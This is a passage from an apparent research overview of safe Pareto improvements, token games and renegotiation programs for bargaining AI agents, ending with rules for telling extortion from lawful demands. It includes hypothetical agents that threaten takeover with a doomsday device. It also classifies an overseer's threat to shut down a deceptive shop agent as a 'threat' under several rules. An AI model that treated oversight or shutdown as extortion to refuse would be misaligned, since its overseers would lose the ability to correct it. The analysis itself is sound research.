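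It is hard to tell when a commitment is a mistake. A model could have good reasons to bind itself or to turn down a particular SPI, so the Center focuses on clear errors instead of trying to make models less willing to commit in general. Training a model to be more hesitant could backfire, because adopting a surrogate goal is itself a commitment, and a hesitant model might put off adopting one for too long. The Center expects clear errors in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and is unsure how much the behaviour of current models reveals about future ones.

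## Safe Pareto improvements: the same contest with less damage

Making a clash less destructive can backfire. When two agents could each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource, a milder clash made both lock in more often, and their average payoff fell. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this by reducing the real damage from a clash while the agents keep bargaining as if the damage were unchanged. Surrogate goals do this for the target of a threat, but SPIs also cover disputes where neither side is clearly the threatener.

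### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, separated by a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Without an army, only its leader can press a demand. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

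| | Bobbesia demands, armed | Refrains, armed | Demands, unarmed | Refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrains, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demands, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrains, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both countries arm, leaving only the four cells at the top left of the game. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

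By default, each parliament tells a commission of experts to make whatever demands it thinks best for the country. The parliaments trust the commissions' judgement but can't predict it. In the one equilibrium that treats the countries alike, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one case in 16. But if each commission expects the other to back down, both demand the desert and war is certain.

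The parliaments may be unable to agree to divide the desert instead. If each expects its own commission to win the desert, each expects a payoff of 2, and no outcome gives both countries that much.

Both parliaments can still gain by changing their instructions. Each tells its commission to stay unarmed, choose only between demanding and refraining, and score the results by the table below. These instructions apply only if the other parliament gives its commission the same ones.

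| | Bobbesia's commission demands, unarmed | Refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland's commission demands, unarmed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrains, unarmed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the numbers from the armed contest, so each commission should demand the desert exactly when it would have before. But if both demand it, two leaders arrive in the desert without armies. The commissions score this clash at −3 (the parliaments might tie the commissions' pay to the scores), but each country actually gets 1. The other three outcomes are worth the same to the countries as before. In the equilibrium where each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

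The altered scores are necessary because if the unarmed commissions used their countries' true payoffs, demanding would always beat refraining. Both would demand, and each country would get 1. A parliament that had expected to win the desert would reject this. The condition is also necessary, because without it Bobbesia could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and get 5.

### What makes the improvement safe

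Suppose some principals would by default have their delegates play a game *G*, but are considering having them play another game, *G*′, instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer call *G*′ an SPI on *G* if every principal is certain to get at least as much from how the delegates play *G*′ as from how they would have played *G*. The SPI is strict if at least one principal might get more. Both definitions use the principals' true payoffs, not the scores they give their delegates.

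The principals don't need to know how the delegates would play either game, but they do need to know how the two ways of playing are related. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about this:

- **Dominated actions can be removed.** Delegates never choose an action if another one is better for them whatever the other side does. Removing such an action doesn't change how they play the rest of the game.
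- **Delegates play games of the same structure in the same way.** Two games have the same structure if their actions can be paired up so that each player's payoff *v* in one game becomes *mv* + *b* in the other, with *m* greater than zero. The numbers *m* and *b* can differ between players. Such a change is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, since it doesn't affect which gambles a player prefers.

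In the Demand Game, the first assumption removes the unarmed actions. The armed contest that remains has the same structure as the new game, with *m* = 1 and *b* = 0, so by the second assumption the commissions will clash harmlessly in exactly the cases where they would have gone to war.

The second assumption is more doubtful for real agents. A commission might be reluctant to risk a war but willing to risk a bad score. If Bobbesia's commission then demanded the desert more often than it would have with armies, Aliceland would sometimes get 0 where it would have got 1. Language models may also respond to details that don't change a game's structure. In the nuclear benchmark described earlier, their advice depended on which country they were advising, though the country's name may have suggested different stakes. The experiments with burned money tested something closer to this assumption,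 and the better methods made models treat harmful and harmless threats almost alike.

### Finding an improvement

To find an SPI like the one in the Demand Game, the principals must search the full game for a smaller game that matches the default contest action for action and is at least as good for everyone in every cell. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether such a game exists is NP-complete, so the principals can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every large game.

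Working out what follows from the assumptions can be easier. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who has a list of games and some assumptions about how play in one relates to play in another. Deciding whether one game is an SPI on another is also intractable in general if the assumptions are arbitrary, but with natural assumptions like the two above, simple steps are enough, such as inferring how games A and C are related from how each is related to B.

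One side can sometimes produce an SPI alone, without altering any delegate. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which Alice, a contract lawyer, negotiates with Bob, who isn't one. Alice gains by hiding loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which is worse for both. If Alice can credibly promise not to use loopholes, Bob has no reason to insist on a simple contract. They still haggle over the terms, but every possible result is now worth exactly one point more to each of them. Deciding whether a game allows this kind of SPI is also NP-complete.

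### Token games

In the Demand Game, Bobbesia has to be sure that Aliceland's commission strongly wants to avoid a clash, even a harmless one. Bobbesia might be able to check this if the commission were a program with readable goals. It seems unattainable to Sauerberg and Oesterheld when the people deciding have a stake in the result.

They propose token games instead, which change the stakes without changing the players. Each player writes an action on a piece of paper, and they all reveal their papers at once. The written actions have no effect by themselves, but the players have agreed beforehand which real actions they will take for each combination. Since those real actions have consequences, the players can make the choices themselves, and anyone can see afterwards whether they kept the agreement.

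*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken in which Player 2 has an extra action.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by default it never concedes. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, 8 compared with at most 6 otherwise. The token game uses that extra value, assuming the players can pay each other.

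| Announcements | Old payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that both really dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 5 |
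| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 4 |

The lottery in the first row gives each player −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2 on average, and no player does worse than before in any row. Every old payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the game has the same structure as before, and a player who would have dared should still dare.

In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, for example, each dares one time in six, whichever game they play. The token game raises each player's average payoff from about 2.67 to 3.83 and cuts the chance of a real crash from 2.8% to 1.2%.

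The players have to keep some chance of a crash. If they instead agreed to take 4 each whenever both dared, daring would always beat swerving, so both would dare and get 4. A player who had expected to win 5 would refuse that agreement. A token game works on the players' real preferences, so a clash in it has to hurt them, whereas a clash in the Demand Game lowers only the commissions' scores.

Some token games don't need payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* describes two countries disputing a sea passage, where a naval clash gives each a payoff of −10. The best joint outcomes have both countries claiming the whole passage, including each other's waters, and one of them sending its navy. That gives one country 8 and the other −1. Neither country would claim so much by default, but they can draw lots over which of them gets the 8 and so turn every default payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, which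 raises each country's payoff from a clash to −4.

Some games can't be improved this way. An outcome has to keep its payoffs if improving it for one player would hurt another. If the default contest between two players contains two such outcomes with different payoffs, each player's rule *mv* + *b* has to leave two different values unchanged, which is only possible if it leaves every value unchanged. In the Demand Game, winning the desert, losing it and sharing it are all such outcomes, so no ordinary token game can improve on it.

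### Burning money, payments and outside bettors

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study what players gain from further commitments, such as committing to destroy some of their own payoff. In one of their examples, a default outcome worth 6 to Player 1 and 2 to Player 2 can't be improved. Player 2 gets more than 2 in some other default outcomes and less in others, so any change to its payoff scale would make it worse off in some of them. Its payoffs therefore have to stay the same everywhere. Another default outcome gives Player 1 4 and Player 2 0. The SPI raises Player 1's payoff there to 5, but every way of giving Player 1 more also gives Player 2 something. The players therefore choose an outcome worth 5 to each, and Player 2 destroys its 5, leaving it with 0.

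Player 2 gains nothing from this arrangement, which is typical. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that if a two-player game has no SPI without burning, an SPI with burning can benefit only one player.

Payments can create SPIs even when the original game has no dominated actions. In one version of Chicken, winning is worth 6 to Player 1 and 5 to Player 2. A token game with payments can turn each of Player 1's payoffs *v* into 0.8*v* + 1.2, which cuts its loss in a crash from 9 to 6. Player 2's payoffs again stay the same.

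If winning is worth 5 to both, every outcome except the crash totals 6, and payments between the players don't help. They can still gain by selling a security to an outsider beforehand. They agree that if both announce that they will dare, both will swerve instead, which gives them 3 each. Each then pays 12 to whoever holds the security. Each player ends up with −9, as in a real crash, and the holder gets 24. The players split the sale price and keep it whatever happens.

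A buyer who expects each player to dare one time in six would value the security at 24/36, or about 0.67. At that price, the players' average total rises from 5.33 to 6, the game's maximum. The same method works in the Demand Game, with a security that pays 8 if both countries demand the desert. If each does so a quarter of the time, the security is worth 0.5 and each country averages 1, as with the altered commissions.

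The scheme works like insurance in reverse, since the players collect money up front and pay out if they clash. It also creates a third party, the buyer, who profits from a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the buyer can't influence how the players behave, and that the players make no commitments before the sale that would raise the price by making a clash more likely. The players also put the proceeds in escrow until the game is over, so that they can't infer from the price what the buyer expects. Among AI agents that anyone can contact, it could be hard to keep the buyer from interfering. Two separate pairs of players could do without an outside buyer by swapping securities with each other.

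Players can use a more direct method if they can prove what they would have done by default. They agree in advance on a better result for each combination of default choices, such as sending leaders whenever both countries would have sent armies. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* shows that such an SPI exists whenever any outcome of the default contest could be made better for one player without being made worse for the others. People can rarely prove what they would have done, but programs may be able to if others can run them.

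### How often an improvement exists

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine actions per player and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table also includes a baseline in which the players agree on a single, possibly random, outcome that is at least as good for both as any outcome in the default contest.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both players can gain |
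|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Altered delegates | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Altered delegates, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Payments make token games far more widely applicable and roughly triple the average gain in the players' total payoff, from 0.046 to 0.151. But 71% of the resulting SPIs benefit only one player. The other player has no reason to object to them, but also no reason to put effort into arranging them. If both players must gain, token games with payments do only slightly better than altered delegates with payments.

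Some of these rates depend on how much the players assume about each other. If they also rule out actions that do worse than a random mixture of other actions, the share of games in which plain token games offer an SPI rises from 9.0% to 13.5%.

Random games are a poor guide to how often real conflicts allow SPIs. They seldom contain an outcome that is much worse for everyone than all the others, such as war, and such outcomes leave the most room for improvement. The comparison between methods is more informative. An ordinary search handled the altered delegates, and the main experiment took about 17 hours on a laptop, so NP-completeness needn't be an obstacle in small games.

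### Why compare only with the default?

An SPI is better than the default for everyone, but a principal that can make binding commitments has options other than the default. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains the gap by noting that, in the original theory, an SPI improves on every way the delegates might play the true game, but not necessarily on other kinds of strategies.

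Suppose Aliceland could publicly order its commission to demand the desert with an army, whatever Bobbesia did. A Bobbesian commission that learned of this in time would do best to refrain, and Aliceland would get 2. Under the SPI, Aliceland might get 2, 1 or 0. So it might prefer to give the order, even though the SPI is certain to be no worse than leaving the matter to the commissions.

One reply is to look for an SPI that improves on every strategy a principal might choose, including orders like this one. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs are meant to do that. Aliceland would keep its order but add a milder outcome that applies if Bobbesia has given the same order.

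Oesterheld has also discussed splitting the decision in two. Aliceland first decides whether to replace war with a harmless clash, then whether to order its commission to insist on the desert. It can still give that order under the SPI, and Bobbesia's commission, which scores a clash at −3, would still do best to refrain. The SPI therefore seems to leave Aliceland no worse off.

This works only if Bobbesia's parliament doesn't overrule its commission. In a real war, the parliament would lose 3 by matching Aliceland's order and nothing by letting the commission refrain. Under the SPI, Bobbesia would get 1 instead of 0 by matching the order, so the parliament would want to overrule the commission, and Aliceland would end up with 1 instead of 2. Both parliaments therefore have to bind themselves to leave all later decisions to delegates who dread the harmless clash. An agent that hasn't yet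 made any commitments could reasonably accept this, but one that already sees a profitable threat to make has a reason to refuse.

### Choosing among several improvements

Many games have more than one SPI, and the principals may disagree about which to use. In the Demand Game, the parliaments could agree that if both commissions demand the desert, the two countries will share it, or that Aliceland or Bobbesia will get all of it. The commissions would score the clash at −3 under any of these rules, so their behaviour wouldn't change. Oesterheld and Conitzer found that SPIs become much easier to compute when principals can attach any achievable result to their delegates' choices in this way. This freedom also gives the principals more SPIs to disagree about.

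According to DiGiovanni, one advantage of SPIs is that agents don't have to agree on a fair division of what they are bargaining over. The selection problem partly undoes this advantage, because agents that insist on different SPIs replace the old bargaining problem with a new one.

The new problem can be much less serious. Each country loses 3 points in a war but gets between 0 and 2 from a clash under any of these rules. Even if Aliceland lets Bobbesia choose the rule, Aliceland gains 3 of a possible 5 points whenever a war would have happened. If it held out for better terms and failed, it would lose those 3 points, whereas success would gain it at most 2 more.

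In the random games, by contrast, a player that gave way usually lost most of the benefit. Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked at games where both players could gain but favoured different SPIs. A player that let the other choose got on average 15% of its own largest possible gain with plain token games, 9% with token games with payments, and 46% with altered delegates. Such disagreements arose in only 0.2% of all games with altered delegates, compared with 8.4% for token games with payments. Payments make it harder to select an SPI because they let players shift gains from one to the other.

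Players lost less when they compromised. When they settled on the Nash bargaining solution, each got on average 62% of its largest possible gain in token games with payments, and 82% with altered delegates. These figures assume that both players know what every SPI is worth to each of them. But an SPI's worth to a player depends on how that player expects the original contest to go, and a player that wants better terms can claim it expected to win easily.

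If two agents each commit to accepting only their own favourite safe Pareto improvement (SPI), they are left with the original contest, including the chance of war. Some renegotiation programs partly solve this selection problem, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

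## Programs that renegotiate after a clash

The token games that Sauerberg and Oesterheld study require the players to sign a joint agreement beforehand, and players who favour different agreements may end up with none. DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed a method that each owner can adopt alone. The owner submits a renegotiation program, which makes the same demands it would have made anyway but looks for a less destructive outcome if those demands clash with the other side's.

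### Original demands first, then a milder outcome

In outline, a renegotiation program works like this:

```
read the other program
if it is not a renegotiation program:
    act on the original demand
otherwise:
    work out what the two original demands would lead to
    if both programs propose the same improvement on that result:
        carry out the improvement
    otherwise:
        act on the original demand
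```

An improvement has to leave neither side worse off than the clash would.

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents, A and B, negotiate over what values to build into a successor. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. A's original program always demands 50% of the successor's values. B's original program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device.

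Now suppose both owners submit renegotiation programs. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, but if the other side refuses, each program proposes that both attempt a takeover without a doomsday device. The proposals match, so the agents fight the less destructive conflict. If only one owner had submitted a renegotiation program, B would have used the device as before.

Adding the renegotiation step never leaves an owner worse off, provided that the other program doesn't treat a renegotiation program worse than it would have treated the original. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or if the two proposals differ, the original demands decide the result. If the proposals match, both sides do at least as well as they would have from the clash.

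### Proposing a list of outcomes

Two programs that each propose a single outcome may fail to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program propose a set of outcomes. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome that no other in the overlap improves on.

In their example, two assistants are arranging a meeting between their owners. Each owner gets 3 points for their own favourite slot, 1 for the other's favourite, 1 for a third slot and 0 for no meeting. Suppose both assistants insist on their owner's favourite, so there is no meeting. The first assistant then proposes a list containing its owner's favourite slot and every outcome that is no better than that slot for either owner. If the second does the same for its own owner, the best outcome on both lists is the third slot, and each owner gets 1 point instead of 0. If the second assistant's list also includes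 the first owner's favourite, the first owner gets 3, so adding the other outcomes to the first list has not made that owner worse off.

In other cases, a longer list can leave a program's owner worse off. Suppose the two programs would otherwise have settled on a lottery worth 2 points to the first owner and 0.8 to the second. If the first program also lists the third slot, the rule might pick that instead, leaving the first owner with 1 point rather than 2. To avoid this, each program reads how the other draws up its list and adjusts its own. The first program could add only outcomes that raise the second owner to 1 point while leaving the first with at least 2.

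The owners still have to use the same rule for picking from the overlap, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this rule doesn't create another bargaining problem. Any result an owner could get under one rule is also possible under any other if the programs change their lists, so no owner has a reason to hold out for a particular rule.

### The guaranteed minimum

Call an outcome efficient if no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other. For each agent *i*, let

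*mᵢ* = the lowest payoff that agent *i* gets in any efficient outcome.

When two agents are dividing something, this is what an agent gets by conceding fully. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair of these payoffs the Pareto meet minimum, following the economist Matthew Rabin. In the meeting example, each agent's payoff is 1 point.

Their main theorem starts from any two programs, *p*₁ and *p*₂, that are each the best choice given what their owner believes about the other side, but that together leave at least one agent with less than *mᵢ*. Each owner can then switch to an extended program, *pᵢ*′, which adds some outcomes to its list. Let *a* be the result that the original programs would have reached. The added outcomes are those that give agent *i* at least the larger of *mᵢ* and its payoff from *a*, and give the other agent *j* exactly the larger of *mⱼ* and its payoff from *a*. Under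 certain assumptions about beliefs,

expected *Uᵢ*(*pᵢ*′, *pⱼ*) ≥ expected *Uᵢ*(*pᵢ*, *pⱼ*) for each agent, and

*Uᵢ*(*p*₁′, *p*₂′) ≥ *mᵢ* for each agent,

where *U* is the payoff from running two programs against each other. In words, each owner expects to do at least as well by extending its program, whatever the other does, and if both extend theirs, neither ends up with less than it would get by conceding fully. The first inequality allows for ties, so the theorem also needs owners to choose the longer list when they are indifferent.

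*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) illustrates the result with two countries dividing a territory worth 100 points. If they fail to agree, they go to war and each lose 50 points. A country that concedes the whole territory gets 0, so under the theorem each country gets at least 0 instead of −50. For instance, they could each get 0 by leaving the territory empty.

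The guarantee is useful only when a clash is worse than surrender. A country that would rather fight than give up the territory already gets more than its minimum from a clash. The minimum can also be very low. In the shop example, if the threatener can demand at most $100, the shop's minimum is a loss of $100, which is much better than the $500 loss from an attack. If the threatener could demand $450, the minimum would be a loss of $450.

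DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that the agents may get barely more than the minimum, even if they renegotiate over many rounds and each round must improve on the last. If each country believes that the other will accept almost any division in the final round, each offers only a little more in every round, and both finish just above 0. They avoid war but waste nearly all of the territory's value. With these numbers, renegotiation is guaranteed to recover no more than half of the 200 points that separate war from a peaceful division.

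### Why the fallback is no better than surrender

If the two countries agreed to split the territory evenly after any clash, each could demand all of it and still get at least half. So neither country would accept less than half, and the agreement would encourage clashes.

A fallback of 0 doesn't do this. If Bobbesia knows that Aliceland won't move from its demand, it can accept whatever Aliceland leaves it, which is at least 0, or clash and get 0, so it never does better by clashing.

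The same reasoning limits what a program should add to its list. In the meeting example, suppose the second assistant would have accepted the first owner's favourite slot, worth 3 points to the first owner and 1 to the second. If the first assistant also lists a coin toss between the two favourite slots, worth 2 points to each owner, the second can drop the first owner's favourite slot from its own list and get the coin toss, leaving the first owner with 2 points instead of 3. The theorem adds only outcomes that give the other side no more than its minimum or what it would have got anyway, whichever is larger, so the other side gains nothing by shortening its list to reach them.

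### Beliefs about punishment, and a flaw in Algorithm 2

The theorem assumes that each owner is certain the other side won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This means that a program that never renegotiates must respond to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the original program inside it, and a program that does renegotiate must not remove anything from its own list in response to the other side adding the fallback.

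The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledged in its 2026 agenda that the second of these beliefs is hard to defend for Algorithm 2, the version of the program that uses lists. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the extended program offers the fallback to anyone who uses the same kind of algorithm, however aggressively they renegotiate. The other side therefore has little to lose by holding out for better terms.

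Suppose that after a clash Aliceland's list is certain to include a division that gives Bobbesia 40, and may include one that gives it 70. Bobbesia's program can accept 40 or insist on 70. If insisting fails and war follows, Bobbesia gets −50, so it should insist only if it is more than 75% sure that Aliceland's list includes the 70. If Aliceland has also offered the fallback, a failure leaves Bobbesia with 0, so it should insist if it is more than about 57% sure. At any confidence between those figures, Aliceland's offer causes Bobbesia to shorten its list, which the theorem assumes won't happen.

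The theorem still holds for any owners who have the required beliefs, but owners facing this program would often have good reason not to have those beliefs.

Under the proposed repair, Aliceland's program would add the fallback offer only if Bobbesia's program didn't renegotiate harder because of it. Insisting on 70 would then risk war again, so Bobbesia would again need 75% confidence before doing so. The Center thinks this repair is straightforward but hasn't formally confirmed that it works.

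Withdrawing the fallback can't deter an agent that never wanted it, however. An agent that fears being exploited if it studies its opponents closely might rely on a crude signal, such as whether they use safe Pareto improvements at all. It could take willingness to renegotiate as softness and demand more. Suppose renegotiation saves an owner 50 points in one encounter in ten, or 5 on average. If agents that refuse to renegotiate extract an extra 30 points from the owner in one encounter in five, the owner loses 6 on average and would do better to refuse too. An agent might also refuse to renegotiate in order to look aggressive. A post summarised in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, a catalogue of its publications, treats this as one of three obstacles to renegotiation, along with higher demands and the problem of choosing among improvements.

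### Committing at the same time and in the open

The theorem also assumes that the owners choose their programs independently. According to Macé and colleagues, each owner must believe that its choice gives almost no evidence about the other's, or else ignore such evidence. Two copies of the same AI system might not meet this condition.

In practice, one agent may commit first and announce it, hoping to influence the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that the first agent's choice of a renegotiation program could also reveal private information, perhaps that it fears a conflict. More speculatively, advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself. The Center reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to depend on the agents committing simultaneously, but the Center still has to check this.

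The hardest assumption to meet in real systems is probably that each side can verify what the other's program would have done in circumstances that didn't arise. B has to know both that A demands 50% and that A would have demanded 50% from a program that doesn't renegotiate. B can easily check this in a short program, because the same demand appears in both branches of the code. If the demand comes from a large neural network, B may have to take this on trust. The Center wants to find out whether a surrogate goal could avoid this problem. If A's owner gave A a surrogate goal and then left all the bargaining to A, B might only need to check that the goal had changed.

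### Higher demands when conflict is cheaper

Agents that expect a mild fallback could make higher demands, just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose A would have given in to B's doomsday device and accepted 20%. Once A knows that a refusal leads only to a contest without the device, it may demand 50%. Agreeing to renegotiate would then lose B that concession, so B won't agree if it foresees this.

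B therefore needs some assurance about how A chose its demand. The Center has identified two conditions that could provide it, though it describes its definitions of both as provisional:

- **Participation independence:** the agent makes the same demand as it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part in the arrangement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent makes the same demand as it would have made if it had known, before choosing the demand, that the other side wouldn't take part.

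An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. In the Center's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side would not take part.

The earlier lock-in game shows how this could happen. In that game, two flexible agents get 50% each, and a clash destroys everything. The table shows A's average payoff if A thinks there is a 25% chance that B will lock in.

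| What A expects | A locks in 60% | A stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| B certainly won't renegotiate, so a clash gives A 0 | 45 | 47.5 |
| B will renegotiate with 90% probability, and A then gets 20 from a clash | 49.5 | 47.5 |

A commits to demanding 60% because it expects B to renegotiate. A's program makes the same demand of every agent, so B can't lower it by refusing to renegotiate, and B does better by renegotiating. But if B doesn't renegotiate, the two agents have a 25% chance of losing everything, a risk A would have avoided had it known B would refuse.

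When owners choose their programs independently, renegotiation programs automatically satisfy participation independence. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, this is enough for each agent to prefer taking part. If one agent can see the other's choice first, the condition has to be built in deliberately. For this case, Macé and colleagues draw on unpublished work to suggest that each party use the program it would have used if the others had been unwilling to renegotiate, and renegotiate only with those who do the same.

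The argument for foreknowledge independence is less settled. One clear benefit, according to the Center, is that an AI system with this property wouldn't become more dangerous to agents that refuse to renegotiate. Building in the property would probably require more planning, because developers would have to keep the expected fallback from influencing earlier decisions about how the system bargains.

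Participation independence alone looks too weak to protect the target of a threat. Suppose the threatener in the shop example thinks there is a 10% chance that the shop will pay $100. Carrying out a refused threat costs the threatener $20, so it would lose $8 on average by threatening, and it leaves the shop alone. Now suppose it also thinks there is a 90% chance that a shop that refuses to pay will offer a fallback in which the threatener calls off the attack and loses nothing. A refusal then costs it only $2 on average, the deterrence threshold falls from one in six to about 2%, and the threat earns it $8.20 on average. If it commits to threatening every shop on this basis, it still meets the condition of participation independence. The shop does better to accept the fallback than to suffer the attack, but it now faces a threat that it would otherwise have deterred.

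The shop could propose a less generous fallback, in which the threatener burns $20 instead of attacking. This leaves the threatener as badly off as attacking would, so the deterrence threshold stays at one in six, and the shop loses nothing. But the threatener gains nothing by accepting this fallback, so it might hold out for the one that saves it $20.

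## Telling extortion from lawful pressure and from oversight

Every policy described so far needs a rule for deciding which demands it covers. The demand backed by junk traffic is clearly extortion, but landlords, tax offices and hosting companies also tell people to pay or face a consequence. If an agent refused all these demands, its principal would soon lose its premises, court cases and website.

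### The baseline problem

Most modern philosophical work on coercion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q if and only if four conditions hold: P aims to keep Q from doing something; P tells Q that, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it worse for Q than not doing it; Q finds this credible; and Q holds back, at least partly to make the consequence less likely.

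An agent can't use this definition to decide what to refuse. The definition requires Q to comply, so under it nobody can coerce an agent that never gives in. Ordinary sales also have the same structure as threats, since a drug company selling a cure could say "your money or your life" just as a robber could.

Refusing a threat leaves the target worse off than it would have been without the proposal, while refusing an offer does not. Philosophers call this point of comparison the baseline. A warning differs from a threat because the speaker would want to carry out the act anyway. An agent therefore has to estimate both the baseline and the speaker's reasons for acting.

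Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but what is expected may not be what is right. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip one beating if the slave does something for him. Measured against what the slave expects, this is an offer. The same would be true if a program flooded the shop's site every Monday for three months and then proposed to skip a week for $100. When the expected course and the right one differ, Nozick uses whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the owner's proposal counts as a threat.

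The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed that the recipient's preferences always determine whether a proposal is coercive. But customers would prefer free electricity, so under this rule a company that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes another case, which Gorr accepts as coercive, in which a man offers to stop watching television if a disapproving neighbour pays him. An agent that refused every proposal that is coercive under this rule would refuse to pay most of its principal's bills.

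Expectations alone don't distinguish threats from offers either. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected to be, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

### Three rules and four cases

Suppose the shop's agent receives four lawful demands:

- A supplier pays the shop $200 a month to sell through its site, and will leave unless the price falls to $150.
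- A creditor lent the shop $1,000 and will sue unless the shop repays it. Losing would cost the shop another $200 in court costs.
- A regulator will fine the shop $5,000 unless it adds a safety notice, which would cost $100.
- An overseer at the company that runs the agent will shut it down unless it stops advertising discounts that don't exist.

The table shows the results of applying three possible rules to these demands and to three forms of extortion. In the last row, a thief has copied the shop's customer records and will sell them unless the shop pays.

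| Demand | Rule 1: refusing leaves the target worse off than no contact with the speaker | Rule 2: the act is costly to the speaker, who would do it only to change behaviour | Rule 3: the act would violate a right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Not a threat | Threat if leaving would cost the supplier money | Not a threat |
| Creditor | Threat | Threat if suing costs more than it recovers | Not a threat |
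| Regulator | Threat | Usually a threat | Not a threat |
| Overseer | Threat | Threat if the company would rather keep the agent running | Not a threat |
| Junk traffic | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Hostile but truthful advertisements | Threat | Threat | Often not a threat |
| Stolen records | Threat | Not a threat | Threat |

**Harm relative to no contact.** This rule correctly classifies the Monday attacks as extortion, because the shop would have had no attacks if the program had never contacted it. It also correctly allows the supplier's threat to leave, which would only return the shop to where it was before they met. But it wrongly classifies the creditor's threat to sue as extortion, because a lawsuit would make the shop repay what it borrowed plus $200, leaving it worse off than if it had never taken the loan. Refusing to repay would waste $200 each time and eventually leave the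 shop unable to borrow.

The result also depends on how far back the comparison goes. Losing the supplier leaves the shop worse off than last month, but perhaps no worse off than before the two first dealt with each other. An extortioner could exploit the longer comparison by hosting the shop's site free for a year, making it hard to move elsewhere, and then demanding a high fee. For such cases, the philosopher David Zimmerman suggested comparing the target's position with what it would have been if the speaker hadn't interfered. His example is an employer who stops people from building boats to leave an island and then offers them work for very low pay.

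One rule identifies extortion as the threat of a costly act meant only to change the target's behaviour. This is close to Schelling's definition of a threat, and it focuses on the speaker. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts such accounts with those that look at how the target's situation changes. The rule suits a refusal policy because it picks out acts that the speaker would have no reason to perform if threats never worked.

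But it also covers much ordinary bargaining. If another site would charge the supplier $160, the supplier gains by leaving, and its demand is a warning. If no other site will take the supplier and it makes $230 a month from the listing before paying the shop, leaving would cost it $30 a month, and the same demand is a threat. The agent usually can't tell which situation the supplier is in. If the agent refuses on principle and the supplier leaves, the shop loses $150 a month that it could have kept. Graded refusal, in which the agent sometimes accepts an unfair offer, is probably better here.

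Law enforcement fits this rule even more closely. A regulator might spend $8,000 in staff time to collect a $5,000 fine because it wants shops to obey. By the earlier cost comparison, refusing to add the notice would save money only if fewer than one in 50 such demands led to a fine, and a regulator with a legal duty to act is unlikely to back down.

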